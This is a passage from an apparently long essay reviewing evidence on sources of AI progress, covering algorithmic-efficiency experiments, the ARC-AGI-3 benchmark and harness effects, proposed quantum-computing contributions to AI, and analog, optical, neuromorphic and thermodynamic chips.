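Hans Gundlach, who also led the study of quantum deep learning, tried to account for that number by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). He and his co-authors replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch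 to transformers from the LSTM (an older network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory), together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have predicted 21.7.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each design they fitted a power law to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

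L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

C is training computation, and the exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much computation with the transformer, and 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much with the LSTM, so each halving multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later components saved computation without making the curve much steeper.

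The team also calculated what it would have cost developers to follow Kaplan's advice on network size if the Chinchilla formula were correct. That waste also grows at large scale. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, they reached these estimates:

| Change | Reduction in computation needed | Share of total gain, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 times | 72% |
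| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88 percent of the total, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000, and the team suggests that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the difference.

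The estimate extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The transformer exponent is also well below the 0.154 that DeepMind found with different data and a different tokenizer. Researchers have spent far less time tuning large LSTMs than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in all the team's sensitivity tests, which makes that finding more reliable than the total.

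### Why scaling and invention are hard to separate

If the finding holds, no single figure can show how much of past progress came from scale and how much from invention. At the computing budgets of 2017, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 77. That saving grew much larger as developers trained it with more computation, though its basic design hardly changed. Scaling the LSTM instead would have wasted most of that computation, and developers would have missed most of the transformer's value if they had kept it at its early scale.

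Measured progress also depends on the baseline. A series of growing transformers appears to become about 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs. The same series shows no progress when compared at each scale with a transformer that is similar except for one design change, because that change gives a constant twofold advantage.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding as conclusive evidence against models in which a better algorithm multiplies the value of any amount of computation. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training computation to use them. "Conclusive" is too strong for an extrapolation this sensitive. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the same finding as only weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a bad guide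 to the future.

The critics can point out that one invention accounts for 72 percent of the measured gain, and Gundlach's team thinks future progress may likewise depend on new designs. Supporters of scaling can answer that the invention needed scale to produce that gain. This also weakens Sutskever's argument that researchers can test new ideas without the largest computers, because a new method whose benefit grows with scale might look unremarkable in a small trial. Sutskever's evidence is that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. Patel objected that the transformer convinced people only as it succeeded at larger and larger scales.

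### Efficiency estimates, and the part that data plays

The training computation needed for a given ability is falling, but estimates of how fast vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, Epoch AI, December 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and used it to estimate the rate. Its main method gives a fall by a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. An alternative regression gives 20, and direct comparisons of models give about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400. Over three years, a factor of 6 a year compounds to 216, and a factor of 20 to 8,000.

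Such estimates are fragile because data is scarce. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extending that one comparison over a year implies a 240-million-fold gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* rightly dismisses that result and gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Apparent agreement between studies can also mislead. Three estimates put the halving time of computing needs at six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they measure different things, since one concerns using models and the other two concern training them.

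Gundlach and colleagues' total is only about 2.1 times a year. Their figure is based on loss and mostly reflects network design, while Epoch's is based on benchmark scores, which better training data can also raise. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of data from that of training recipes. Patel and a co-author trained networks on combinations of publicly available recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They put the combined gain at 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years, well short of the 44 times that multiplying the two factors would give.

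The experiment used small networks, which may benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered text. Patel and his co-author also think the main value of model research was in making larger runs possible, because networks become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren (2026) warns from experience of training models that scaling is harder than just adding computation.

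### Barriers that fell, and ARC-AGI-3

Supporters of scaling reply that later models have repeatedly overcome barriers named by critics, without a change in basic design. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that critics scoffed at GPT-3 in 2020, including in a critique titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested in *What game over for the latest paradigm* that some important tasks might not improve with scale. His clearest example was a test of understanding implied meaning. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer is "I wore gloves", a listener understands "no". *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), by the researchers who created the test, reported that most kinds of model scored close to chance, but that models fine-tuned on individual examples of instructions did much better. Models had begun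 to improve on this task without a new architecture, though mainly because of a change in training rather than an increase in size.

Reasoning models raise the same difficulty. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. If that is right, the network's design stayed the same while a different training method received much more computation. Supporters of scaling can count this as scaling, but Sutskever is reluctant to, because he thinks the important question is whether developers have found a more productive use for their computers.

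ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet and colleagues designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on hidden puzzles from the first version. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on that version in tests verified by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks.

The latest version is closer to what Sutskever thinks is missing. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes unfamiliar turn-based games in which a system has to explore and work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some games hidden so that systems can't memorise them. The score also depends on efficiency compared with people, so a score of 60 percent doesn't mean that a system finished 60 percent of the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*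 explains that a system earns no bonus for being faster than the human baseline.

People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. Around the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the best score among leading AI models was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's newest flagship model scored 62.7 percent on 3 September with the organisation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. Astra scored 99.9 percent the same day with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model has in view as it plays.

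The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores can't come from a larger network or more training, because the model was the same. ARC Prize uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. It has reason to be careful. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists a general-purpose agent harness at 5.2 percent on the public games and a second harness, whose builders put in as much human intelligence as they could, at 95.3 percent. Context management is more general than advice on how to play, but engineers still designed that method.

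The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent is harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed enough about their training runs for outsiders to tell how much of the gain came from computation, data or method, or even to confirm that the basic design stayed the same. Developers also had months in which they could have trained models on similar games. That would have improved play on the hidden games without any memorisation, and it is the kind of test preparation Sutskever suspects. Training a model with an early-2026 recipe and Astra's budget would help separate the effects of scale and method, but only the developers could do it.

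The scores are strong evidence against the claim that systems of the current kind can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that such systems need far more training data than people, because the benchmark measures moves within a game, not prior experience. The scores also don't show whether a system retains what it has learned. A person who plays one of these games is better at it the next day, but a model with fixed parameters starts again unless notes from earlier play were saved outside it.

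## The view that quantum computers will give AI what classical machines cannot

In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) predict that AI and quantum computing will have merged by AI's hundredth birthday, around the middle of this century. Supporters of scaling and their critics both assume that AI will keep running on classical chips. Maria Spiropulu, a particle physicist at the California Institute of Technology, co-founded a quantum networking company. Hartmut Neven founded Google's quantum AI laboratory in 2012 and still leads it. Both have a stake in the prediction, and Neven's laboratory took part in many of the experiments they cite.

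Their essay, in the journal *Daedalus*, makes an argument with four steps:

1. Information always takes the form of some arrangement of matter, so the laws of physics determine which operations an information-processing system can perform.
2. Those laws are quantum mechanical, and they allow operations that classical computers can't perform efficiently.
3. Some of these operations are useful to AI.
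4. The most advanced AI systems will therefore end up using them.

Few physicists would dispute that physics sets the limits of computation. The claim that quantum computers can exceed classical ones is well supported but unproven. The main example in Spiropulu and Neven's essay is factoring, for which about fifty years of searching have produced no fast classical method. They estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. But AI systems rarely need to factor large numbers, so the argument depends on finding quantum operations that AI can use. Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy quantum algorithms that scale better than classical ones and consider many useful for AI, though better scaling doesn't guarantee a faster result on a real machine.

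The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it would hold even for an AI system that did all its reasoning on GPUs and occasionally sent a chemistry problem to a quantum computer. It leaves out cost, too. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to keep using mostly classical equipment, because there will probably always be tasks that quantum computers do only about as well as classical ones.

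Spiropulu and Neven describe three main ways quantum computers could help: faster optimization, learning directly from quantum states, and training data that quantum computers calculate. They also discuss search, linear algebra and learning from ordinary data.

The essay ends with a much more speculative idea. Neven and several co-authors have proposed that a moment of consciousness arises whenever a quantum state enters a superposition, and the essay suggests that only quantum AI could expand human consciousness. The proposed test would link a human brain to a quantum computer. The supporting evidence, on how strongly different isotopes of xenon act as anaesthetics, is early and unpublished. The claims about optimization and data do not depend on this idea.

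### Faster optimization

Optimization means finding the best of many possible solutions, such as the shortest delivery route. Training a neural network is also optimization. According to Spiropulu and Neven, a quantum computer can match the quality of a classical solution in quadratically fewer steps for many classes of problem, and in exponentially fewer for some. They think quantum AI would plausibly beat classical AI at chess or Go, because choosing a move is a form of optimization.

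This claim needs speedups larger than quadratic, because quadratic ones have poor prospects once the slowness of quantum hardware is counted. According to the essay's own table, those larger speedups exist only for very specific optimization problems, so the forecast about chess and Go is a guess. A recent example of such a speedup comes from Decoded Quantum Interferometry, an algorithm for finding a polynomial that satisfies as many of a list of constraints as possible. Tomašev and colleagues say nobody yet knows which other problems have the structure it needs, and that an exponential advantage across optimization in general would contradict widely held conjectures about hard problems. Classical methods also remain highly competitive with quantum annealers, the machines companies have built specifically for optimization.

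### Learning directly from quantum states

A classical AI system can learn about a quantum object only from measurement results. A quantum computer could store the object's quantum states without measuring them and process several together.

*Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) proved that this can reduce the number of experiments exponentially, and demonstrated a large reduction on one of Google's chips. *Science* published it in 2022.

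In their main task, a learner has to identify a pattern hidden in an unknown quantum state. Measuring a qubit along one of three axes, X, Y or Z, gives +1 or −1 and destroys the information about the other two axes. Each copy of the state has n qubits and the same hidden pattern, which assigns an axis to some or all of the qubits. If the learner measures those qubits along the assigned axes and multiplies the results, the product has the same sign 97.5 percent of the time. For any other pattern, the product is random. Only after all the measurements are over does the learner hear two candidate patterns and have to say which is the real one.

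A conventional experimenter measures each copy separately, without knowing which patterns will matter. If a pattern covers every qubit of a 20-qubit state, randomly chosen axes match it about once in 3²⁰ (3.5 billion) attempts. Cleverer measurements do better, but Huang and his co-authors proved that every conventional strategy needs a number of copies that grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of qubits and 2ⁿ is about a million for 20 qubits.

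The quantum strategy stores two copies and measures them jointly. No experimenter can know both the X result and the Z result for one qubit, but a single joint measurement on a pair of qubits, one from each copy, gives the product of their X results, of their Y results and of their Z results. Measuring all n pairs this way gives a value for every possible pattern at once. These values average about 0.90 for the real pattern and zero for every other pattern. In theory, a fixed number of copies is therefore enough, however large n is.

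The experiment used up to 40 qubits on Google's Sycamore chip, 20 for one copy of the unknown state and 20 as memory for the second. The chip was noisy, with readout errors of 3 to 7 percent per qubit. The team trained a small neural network on noiseless simulations of fewer than eight qubits, then used it to interpret the real data for 8 to 20 qubits. When the team measured copies separately, it couldn't reach 70 percent accuracy for ten or more qubits within 5,000 experiments. With joint measurements, it reached that accuracy in far fewer experiments than the proven minimum for any conventional strategy.

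A better classical algorithm can't remove this advantage, because the separate measurements don't contain enough information to identify the pattern. The advantage applies even to states without entanglement, such as those in this experiment.

But the saving is in experiments, so it matters only to someone studying an unknown quantum state who can't get enough copies of it. Huang's team prepared the unknown states inside the quantum processor. A real application would need a sensor that captures a quantum state from the outside world and a way to move that state into the computer without measuring it (quantum transduction). Tomašev and colleagues say the practical uses remain unclear. They point out that most of today's quantum sensors rely on single particles or groups of independent ones, whereas researchers have found the largest learning advantages for states of many particles.

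Later work has reduced the memory such schemes need. *Exponential learning advantages with conjugate states and minimal quantum memory* (2024) obtains exponential savings with a small, fixed overhead when each state comes with its complex conjugate, a copy in which the imaginary part of every amplitude has the opposite sign. *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit* (2026), an experimental paper from August, claims an exponential advantage with one qubit. Smaller memories would make quantum-assisted sensors easier to build, but the sensors would be useful only if there were signals worth detecting.

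### Training data that quantum computers calculate

A quantum computer could produce training data for an ordinary neural network by calculating properties of molecules or materials. This would not require a quantum sensor. After training, the network would run on classical chips.

Chemistry depends mostly on how electrons arrange themselves. An exact description of N particles that each have two possible values takes 2^N amplitudes, as it does for N qubits. For 50 particles, storing the amplitudes at 16 bytes each takes about 18 petabytes. Chemists avoid this by using approximations, the simplest of which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others. This works well when one arrangement of the electrons dominates.

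Electrons are strongly correlated when many arrangements contribute about equally to their quantum state. The position of each electron then depends heavily on the positions of the others, and no single arrangement is a good starting point for a calculation. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* gives two unsolved examples. One is FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that converts nitrogen from the air into a form living things can use. The other is the Fermi-Hubbard model, a simplified model of electrons on a two-dimensional grid. Physicists still don't know whether it becomes a superconductor.

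Among the usual classical methods, greater accuracy requires more computing time. Density functional theory (DFT) relies on an approximate formula for how electrons influence one another, and doubling the size of the molecule makes the calculation take 8 to 16 times as long. With the more accurate coupled-cluster method, the same doubling makes the calculation take at least 64 times as long, which restricts the method to small molecules.

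A few accurate results can still improve many approximate ones if the errors of the faster method vary smoothly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemist wants the energy of a molecule for 100,000 arrangements of its atoms. DFT can calculate all of them, but its error grows as one bond stretches. A quantum computer then calculates 200 of the energies accurately, mostly with that bond stretched, and a neural network learns to predict the difference between the two methods. Adding the predicted difference to the DFT values improves the other 99,800. Chemists already train networks on computationally demanding classical calculations for small molecules. The approach fails if the error changes abruptly between the sampled points.

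The data also have to come out of the quantum computer in a useful form. Reconstructing a whole quantum state would take a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the number of qubits. A classical shadow takes far fewer. It is a set of records from random measurements that a classical computer can later use to estimate many properties of the state. In the simplest version, the quantum computer repeatedly prepares a fresh copy of the state, measures each qubit along a randomly chosen axis, and stores the axes and results. To estimate how the Z results of two qubits are related, a program averages the product of their results over the records in which both were measured along Z, about one in nine.

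The same records can be reused for other pairs and other axes, so the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of properties. But only one record in 3^k is usable for a property that involves k qubits, so classical shadows suit properties of a few qubits at a time. Huang's team used classical shadows for the conventional half of its experiment, where the patterns could cover all the qubits, and the method performed little better than chance.

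Tomašev and colleagues suspect that training data may be quantum computers' first contribution to AI with real-world impact. AI systems already do useful work in chemistry and materials science, so better data could be used immediately. Some problems in both fields are hard to calculate classically and hard to measure precisely, and accurate results there could improve a model disproportionately. The work also divides conveniently between the two kinds of machine. The quantum computer can measure each state immediately instead of storing it and doesn't have to load a large classical dataset, while classical chips handle the learning and all later predictions.

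These are good reasons for ranking training data above the other proposals, but the claim is still a forecast. Tomašev and his co-authors think reliable data on a wide range of problems will probably require error-corrected machines. They also note that nobody has built a large standard dataset of quantum states comparable to the image collections that helped computer vision.

### Quantum Echoes

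Google's Quantum Echoes experiment is an early step towards this use. In *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics*, Abanin, Acharya and colleagues (2025) measured out-of-time-order correlators (OTOCs), which track how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system. Google's Willow chip ran a sequence of operations, disturbed one qubit, ran the sequence backwards and then measured a distant qubit. If the two qubits had not yet influenced each other, the distant one returned to its starting value. If they had, the reversal was imperfect, and the mismatch showed how far the influence had travelled. Running this loop twice gives a second-order OTOC, which depends on interference between many paths and is harder for a classical computer to calculate.

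The team tested classical shortcuts on circuits of 40 qubits, small enough to simulate exactly. For the first-order OTOC, the best shortcut was about as accurate as the chip, with signal-to-noise ratios of 5.3 and 5.4. For the interference part of the second-order OTOC, the shortcut's ratio fell to 1.1, while the chip's was 3.9. On circuits of 65 qubits, the chip took 2.1 hours per circuit. The team estimated that Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, would need 3.2 years, or about 13,000 times as long.

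That comparison depends on the best classical method the team could find, and a better one could narrow the gap. Another quantum computer could check the answers, but none had done so when Science News covered the result that October in *Quantum ‘echoes’ reveal the potential of Google’s quantum computer*. The circuits were random and didn't represent any real material. In a separate demonstration, the team used OTOCs to recover one unknown setting in a 34-qubit circuit. However, a classical computer had generated the target data, and the paper calls the circuits a toy model.

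Google's announcement, *A verifiable quantum advantage* (Mi and Kechedzhi, 2025), names nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) as a real-world use for quantum computing. Chemists use NMR to work out the structure of molecules from magnetic interactions between atomic nuclei. These interactions weaken with the cube of the distance, so standard methods can measure distances between carbon atoms only up to about 6 ångströms (Å), or 6 ten-billionths of a metre. An echo that passes through many nuclei could reveal longer distances. But interpreting it requires simulating all those nuclei together, and the computation this takes on a classical machine grows exponentially with their number.

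In *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes*, Zhang, Cortiñas and colleagues (2025) tried the method on toluene, a small molecule with a ring of six carbon atoms. They recorded echoes from a real sample in a spectrometer, then simulated the same echoes for different distances between two neighbouring hydrogen atoms on the ring. They chose the distance whose simulation best matched the recorded echoes.

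| Source of the estimate | Distance between the hydrogen atoms, in Å |
|---|---|
| Earlier reference measurement | 2.46 ± 0.01 |
| Classical simulation, all the data | 2.47 ± 0.01 |
| Classical simulation, only the data points used with Willow | 2.45 ± 0.02 |
| Simulation on Willow | 2.44 ± 0.04 |

Willow's answer agreed with the reference but was the least precise of the four. The toluene sample had only nine magnetic nuclei per molecule, and their state takes 512 amplitudes to describe, so an ordinary computer can simulate it easily. The team also estimated the average angle between the two rings of a larger molecule, and their result agreed with independent measurements. Google's AI coding agent AlphaEvolve helped design the quantum circuits for that molecule.

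Spiropulu and Neven describe the calculation of OTOCs as the first AI-relevant algorithm on which a quantum computer has outperformed classical supercomputers. This merges two results, a calculation on random circuits that was too slow for Frontier and one on toluene that was easy for a classical computer. A calculation on a molecule that is too large to simulate classically, but whose structure chemists can check another way, would support the claim much better. Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend the method to proteins, especially those attached to membranes or to other molecules, for which experimental data are scarce. Google said its results cleared a path to useful applications within five years, according to Bloomberg's *Google Unveils Quantum Computing Breakthrough on Willow Chip* (2025).

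### Neural networks as competitors

Neural networks on classical chips may solve much of chemistry before quantum computers are ready. Some learn from classical calculations and experiments, as AlphaFold did to predict how proteins fold. Others need no training data. In 2017 the physicists Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer used a neural network to represent a quantum state. The network receives an arrangement of the particles and outputs its amplitude, so a manageable number of parameters replaces the 2^N amplitudes that would have to be stored for N two-state particles. A program then adjusts the parameters to lower the energy. The ground state has the lowest average energy of any state, so if two networks give different energies, the lower one is closer to the ground state's energy.

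Quantum Frontiers is hopeful about quantum computers but accepts that there may be no fundamental barrier to a sufficiently advanced AI solving the open problems of chemistry. Chemists usually care about one molecule, or about a material with a few adjustable conditions, and its properties tend to change smoothly with those conditions. A neural network can learn such a relationship from examples.

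Proponents of this view reply that training examples are missing where they matter most. The classical methods that normally produce training data fail when quantum effects are strongest, and experiments on such systems are often too difficult, slow or unreliable to supply the data instead. A network trained on easier molecules then has to extrapolate to the hard ones. Spiropulu and Neven give the example of fusion fuel just before it ignites, where physicists need to know how fast the surrounding plasma slows down energetic particles. Experiments under these conditions last a billionth of a second or less, and Spiropulu and Neven estimate that one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

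The reply works well against networks that learn from data but doesn't answer Carleo and Troyer's approach, so the advocates have to rely on that approach's practical limits. Tomašev and colleagues report that such networks are still very hard to train for large, strongly correlated systems, and that errors build up when they simulate changes over a long time. Spiropulu and Neven similarly hold that classical methods can sometimes approximate a molecule's ground state but aren't precise enough for its motion. They also argue that nature must have produced its systems efficiently, so a quantum computer should be able to simulate them efficiently. That argument gives a reason to expect quantum computers to succeed, but it doesn't rule out classical computers doing the same.

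Quantum Frontiers also describes a stronger possibility, that training data wouldn't be enough and an AI system would need a quantum computer for every prediction. This could happen if some measurable property of a quantum system were easy for a quantum computer to calculate, possible to verify, and hard for classical computers in typical cases, not just rare ones. Google's second-order out-of-time-order correlators (OTOCs) for random circuits are the first demonstrated candidate. No one knows whether anything similar occurs in natural materials.

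Even if quantum computing succeeded completely in chemistry, predicting the energies of molecules more accurately wouldn't make a network better at mathematics, programming or legal argument. Tomašev and his co-authors expect quantum training data to spread to other areas of AI eventually and think AI agents might use quantum computers as tools, but they don't explain how either would improve general reasoning. A research agent with such a tool could complete some tasks in chemistry and physics that are now out of reach, which is a real gain in capability. Outside those fields the benefit would be indirect, for example through better materials for computer chips.

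## The view that other unconventional chips will matter sooner

Supporters of other unconventional chips point out that neural networks already rely on matrix multiplication, which tolerates small errors. A chip built for that one operation, using ordinary electronics or light rather than quantum effects, could in principle do it with far less energy than a GPU. Several such chips already run small networks, and one runs a language model with 8 billion parameters.

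The promised gain is smaller than quantum computing's. Many of these chips are analog, meaning that they represent a number by a physical quantity such as a voltage instead of a string of bits. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reports that analog computers can compute the same functions as digital ones. The same problems also take polynomial time on both, provided that an analog machine's effort is measured by the distance its state travels rather than by elapsed time. We should therefore not expect exponential speedups from analog chips. They offer cheaper computation, so their effect on capability depends on how much extra computation still improves AI. By Epoch AI's main estimate, better methods bring a gain of a factor of 6 a year, so a chip that made all AI work five times cheaper would be worth slightly less than one year of better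 methods.

### The cost of moving numbers

A GPU keeps most of a model's parameters in separate memory chips and must fetch them for every token it generates. Processors have long improved faster than memory. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1995, as *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) recounts.

Fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation takes a few, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Those figures are for an old manufacturing process, but the gap is still wide. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) considers a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 14 gigabytes. At 20 picojoules per bit, fetching all the parameters takes 2.24 joules per token. The arithmetic takes about 14 billion operations at 3 picojoules each, or 0.042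 joules, roughly a fiftieth as much. Fetching also limits speed, because memory that delivers 3 terabytes a second needs 4.7 milliseconds to supply 14 gigabytes. One user therefore can't get more than about 214 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

These sums overstate the problem for a busy data centre, which processes many users' requests together so that it can fetch the parameters once for all of them. With 50 users, fetching the parameters would use about as much energy per token as the arithmetic. But sharing doesn't help with the key-value cache, the stored results for earlier tokens that attention reads at every step. Each user has a separate cache, and it grows with every token. The memory problem is therefore worst for long reasoning and for very fast replies to a single user.

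### Computing inside the memory

Analog in-memory computing multiplies inputs by weights where the weights are stored, so it avoids fetching them. A grid of tiny devices holds the weights as conductances, and the inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire. For example, inputs of 0.2 and 0.3 volts to devices in one column with conductances of 1 and 2 microsiemens produce currents of 0.2 and 0.6 microamps, which add up to 0.8 microamps. A grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns performs a million multiplications at once.

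IBM has one of the best measured results. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, a peer-reviewed paper by Mackin and Rasch, describes running a small transformer with 7.1 million distinct weights, stored in 28.3 million phase-change devices, about four per weight. On seven language-understanding tasks, its average accuracy was 1.8 percent below that of the same model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The accuracy is good, but the model is about a thousandth the size of a small modern language model, and it fitted on the chip partly because its 12 layers share one set of weights. An earlier IBM chip, described in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, ran a speech network with 45 million weights but lacked the digital circuits that a product would need for the rest of the computation.

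Denser memory could narrow the gap in size. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) presents a building block based on the stacked flash memory used for data storage, which holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, 8 billion weights would occupy about 1,670 square millimetres, roughly the area of two of the largest chips that factories make. Other researchers have designed analog memory for the key-value cache. Ulmann and colleagues report that one such design would cut energy use by a factor of up to 10,000 and delay by a factor of up to 100 compared with GPUs, with text performance similar to GPT-2, a model from 2019.

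### Computing with light

In the simplest optical processors, the brightness of a beam represents a number. A component that dims the beam multiplies the number by a fraction, and a detector that receives several beams adds their values. Light can do this very quickly and without charging and discharging long wires, which uses much of the energy in electronic chips.

In April 2025 *Nature* published papers on optical processors from two companies, Lightmatter and Lightelligence. Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* called the work a major leap forward for optical processors. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* says that its processor ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. None of them had to be retrained, and their accuracy was close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. The processor performed 65.5 trillion operations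 a second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power.

That works out at about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. Microsoft's optical computing team puts the latest GPUs at up to 4.5 trillion, though at 8-bit precision, which takes less energy. The comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that Lightmatter's processor saved energy. The company did show that light can be accurate enough. It has since turned to using light to connect conventional chips, and describes connecting millions of them as "the problem to solve".

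*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (also *Nature*, 2025), describes a Microsoft machine that sends signals round a loop of optics and analog electronics until they stop changing. This makes the machine resistant to noise. Suppose each trip round the loop halves a number and adds 1. Starting from 0, the number goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and settles at 2. An error at any point halves on every later trip.

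The prototype has 16 tiny lights, 16 detectors and 256 weights at 9-bit precision. It recognised handwritten digits with about 95 percent accuracy, or 98 percent when the team ran 16 small networks on it in turn, for 4,096 weights in total. Conventional networks with the same numbers of parameters scored about 95 and 97 percent, respectively. But an ordinary computer first compressed each 784-pixel image to 16 numbers, which takes 12,544 weights, so light handled about 2 percent of the weights in the smaller version.

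Kalinin's team projects that a machine with 100 million weights would perform 500 trillion operations per joule, over 100 times the GPU figure. That is about 400,000 times as many weights as the prototype holds at once. Other optical hardware is also small. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted machine whose optical grid has nine inputs and three outputs.

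### Chips that use spikes or noise

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by placing memory next to many simple units that send a signal, or spike, only when their accumulated input reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a unit that receives three inputs of 0.4 stays silent after the first two and fires after the third. Silent units use little energy, so the saving depends on most of the network being silent most of the time. Transformers don't work this way, so developers have to choose or design a network that does.

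*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) tests a language model on Intel's research chip. The model has 370 million parameters and avoids matrix multiplication. The team ran one block of it on one chip, used that to estimate the performance of the whole model, and compared the estimate with transformers of similar size on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. This is weak evidence about data centres. The model also became more efficient on long texts when it ran on an ordinary GPU, so some of the benefit comes from the model's design rather than the new chip.

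Thermodynamic chips use electrical noise as part of the calculation. Their simplest component is the probabilistic bit, a circuit that flips at random between 0 and 1 with adjustable odds. If two of these bits are connected so that they tend to agree, 00 and 11 come up more often than 01 and 10, and reading the circuit gives a random sample from that distribution. Unlike qubits, probabilistic bits can't produce interference.

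A natural use for thermodynamic computers is running diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. On a GPU, a neural network calculates every step. *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (2023) proposes giving each feature of the data, such as a pixel, its own physical variable, connecting the variables to match the dataset, and measuring them after they evolve. In *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025), training adjusts the connections until the system's natural motion removes the noise, though the system had not yet been built in hardware.

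Two start-ups, Extropic and Normal Computing, are developing thermodynamic chips. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites peer-reviewed papers on both companies' approaches, one in *Nature Communications* (2025) on Normal's and one in *npj Unconventional Computing* (2026) on Extropic's. Measured improvements over a GPU on tasks that matter to AI developers are much harder to find. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) reports a theoretical saving of about ten million times and states that "the remaining work is engineering". Most of the other approaches in this group have run into difficulty with engineering, so thermodynamic chips look like the least proven of them.

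### One model per chip

The Canadian start-up Taalas builds a model's weights into the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them. Its HC1 chip, which measures 815 square millimetres and is made with an ordinary 6-nanometre process, runs the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Taalas reports a speed of over 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. To match that, a conventional chip storing the weights at 4 bits each would have to read 68 terabytes a second, more than 20 times the memory speed in the earlier example.

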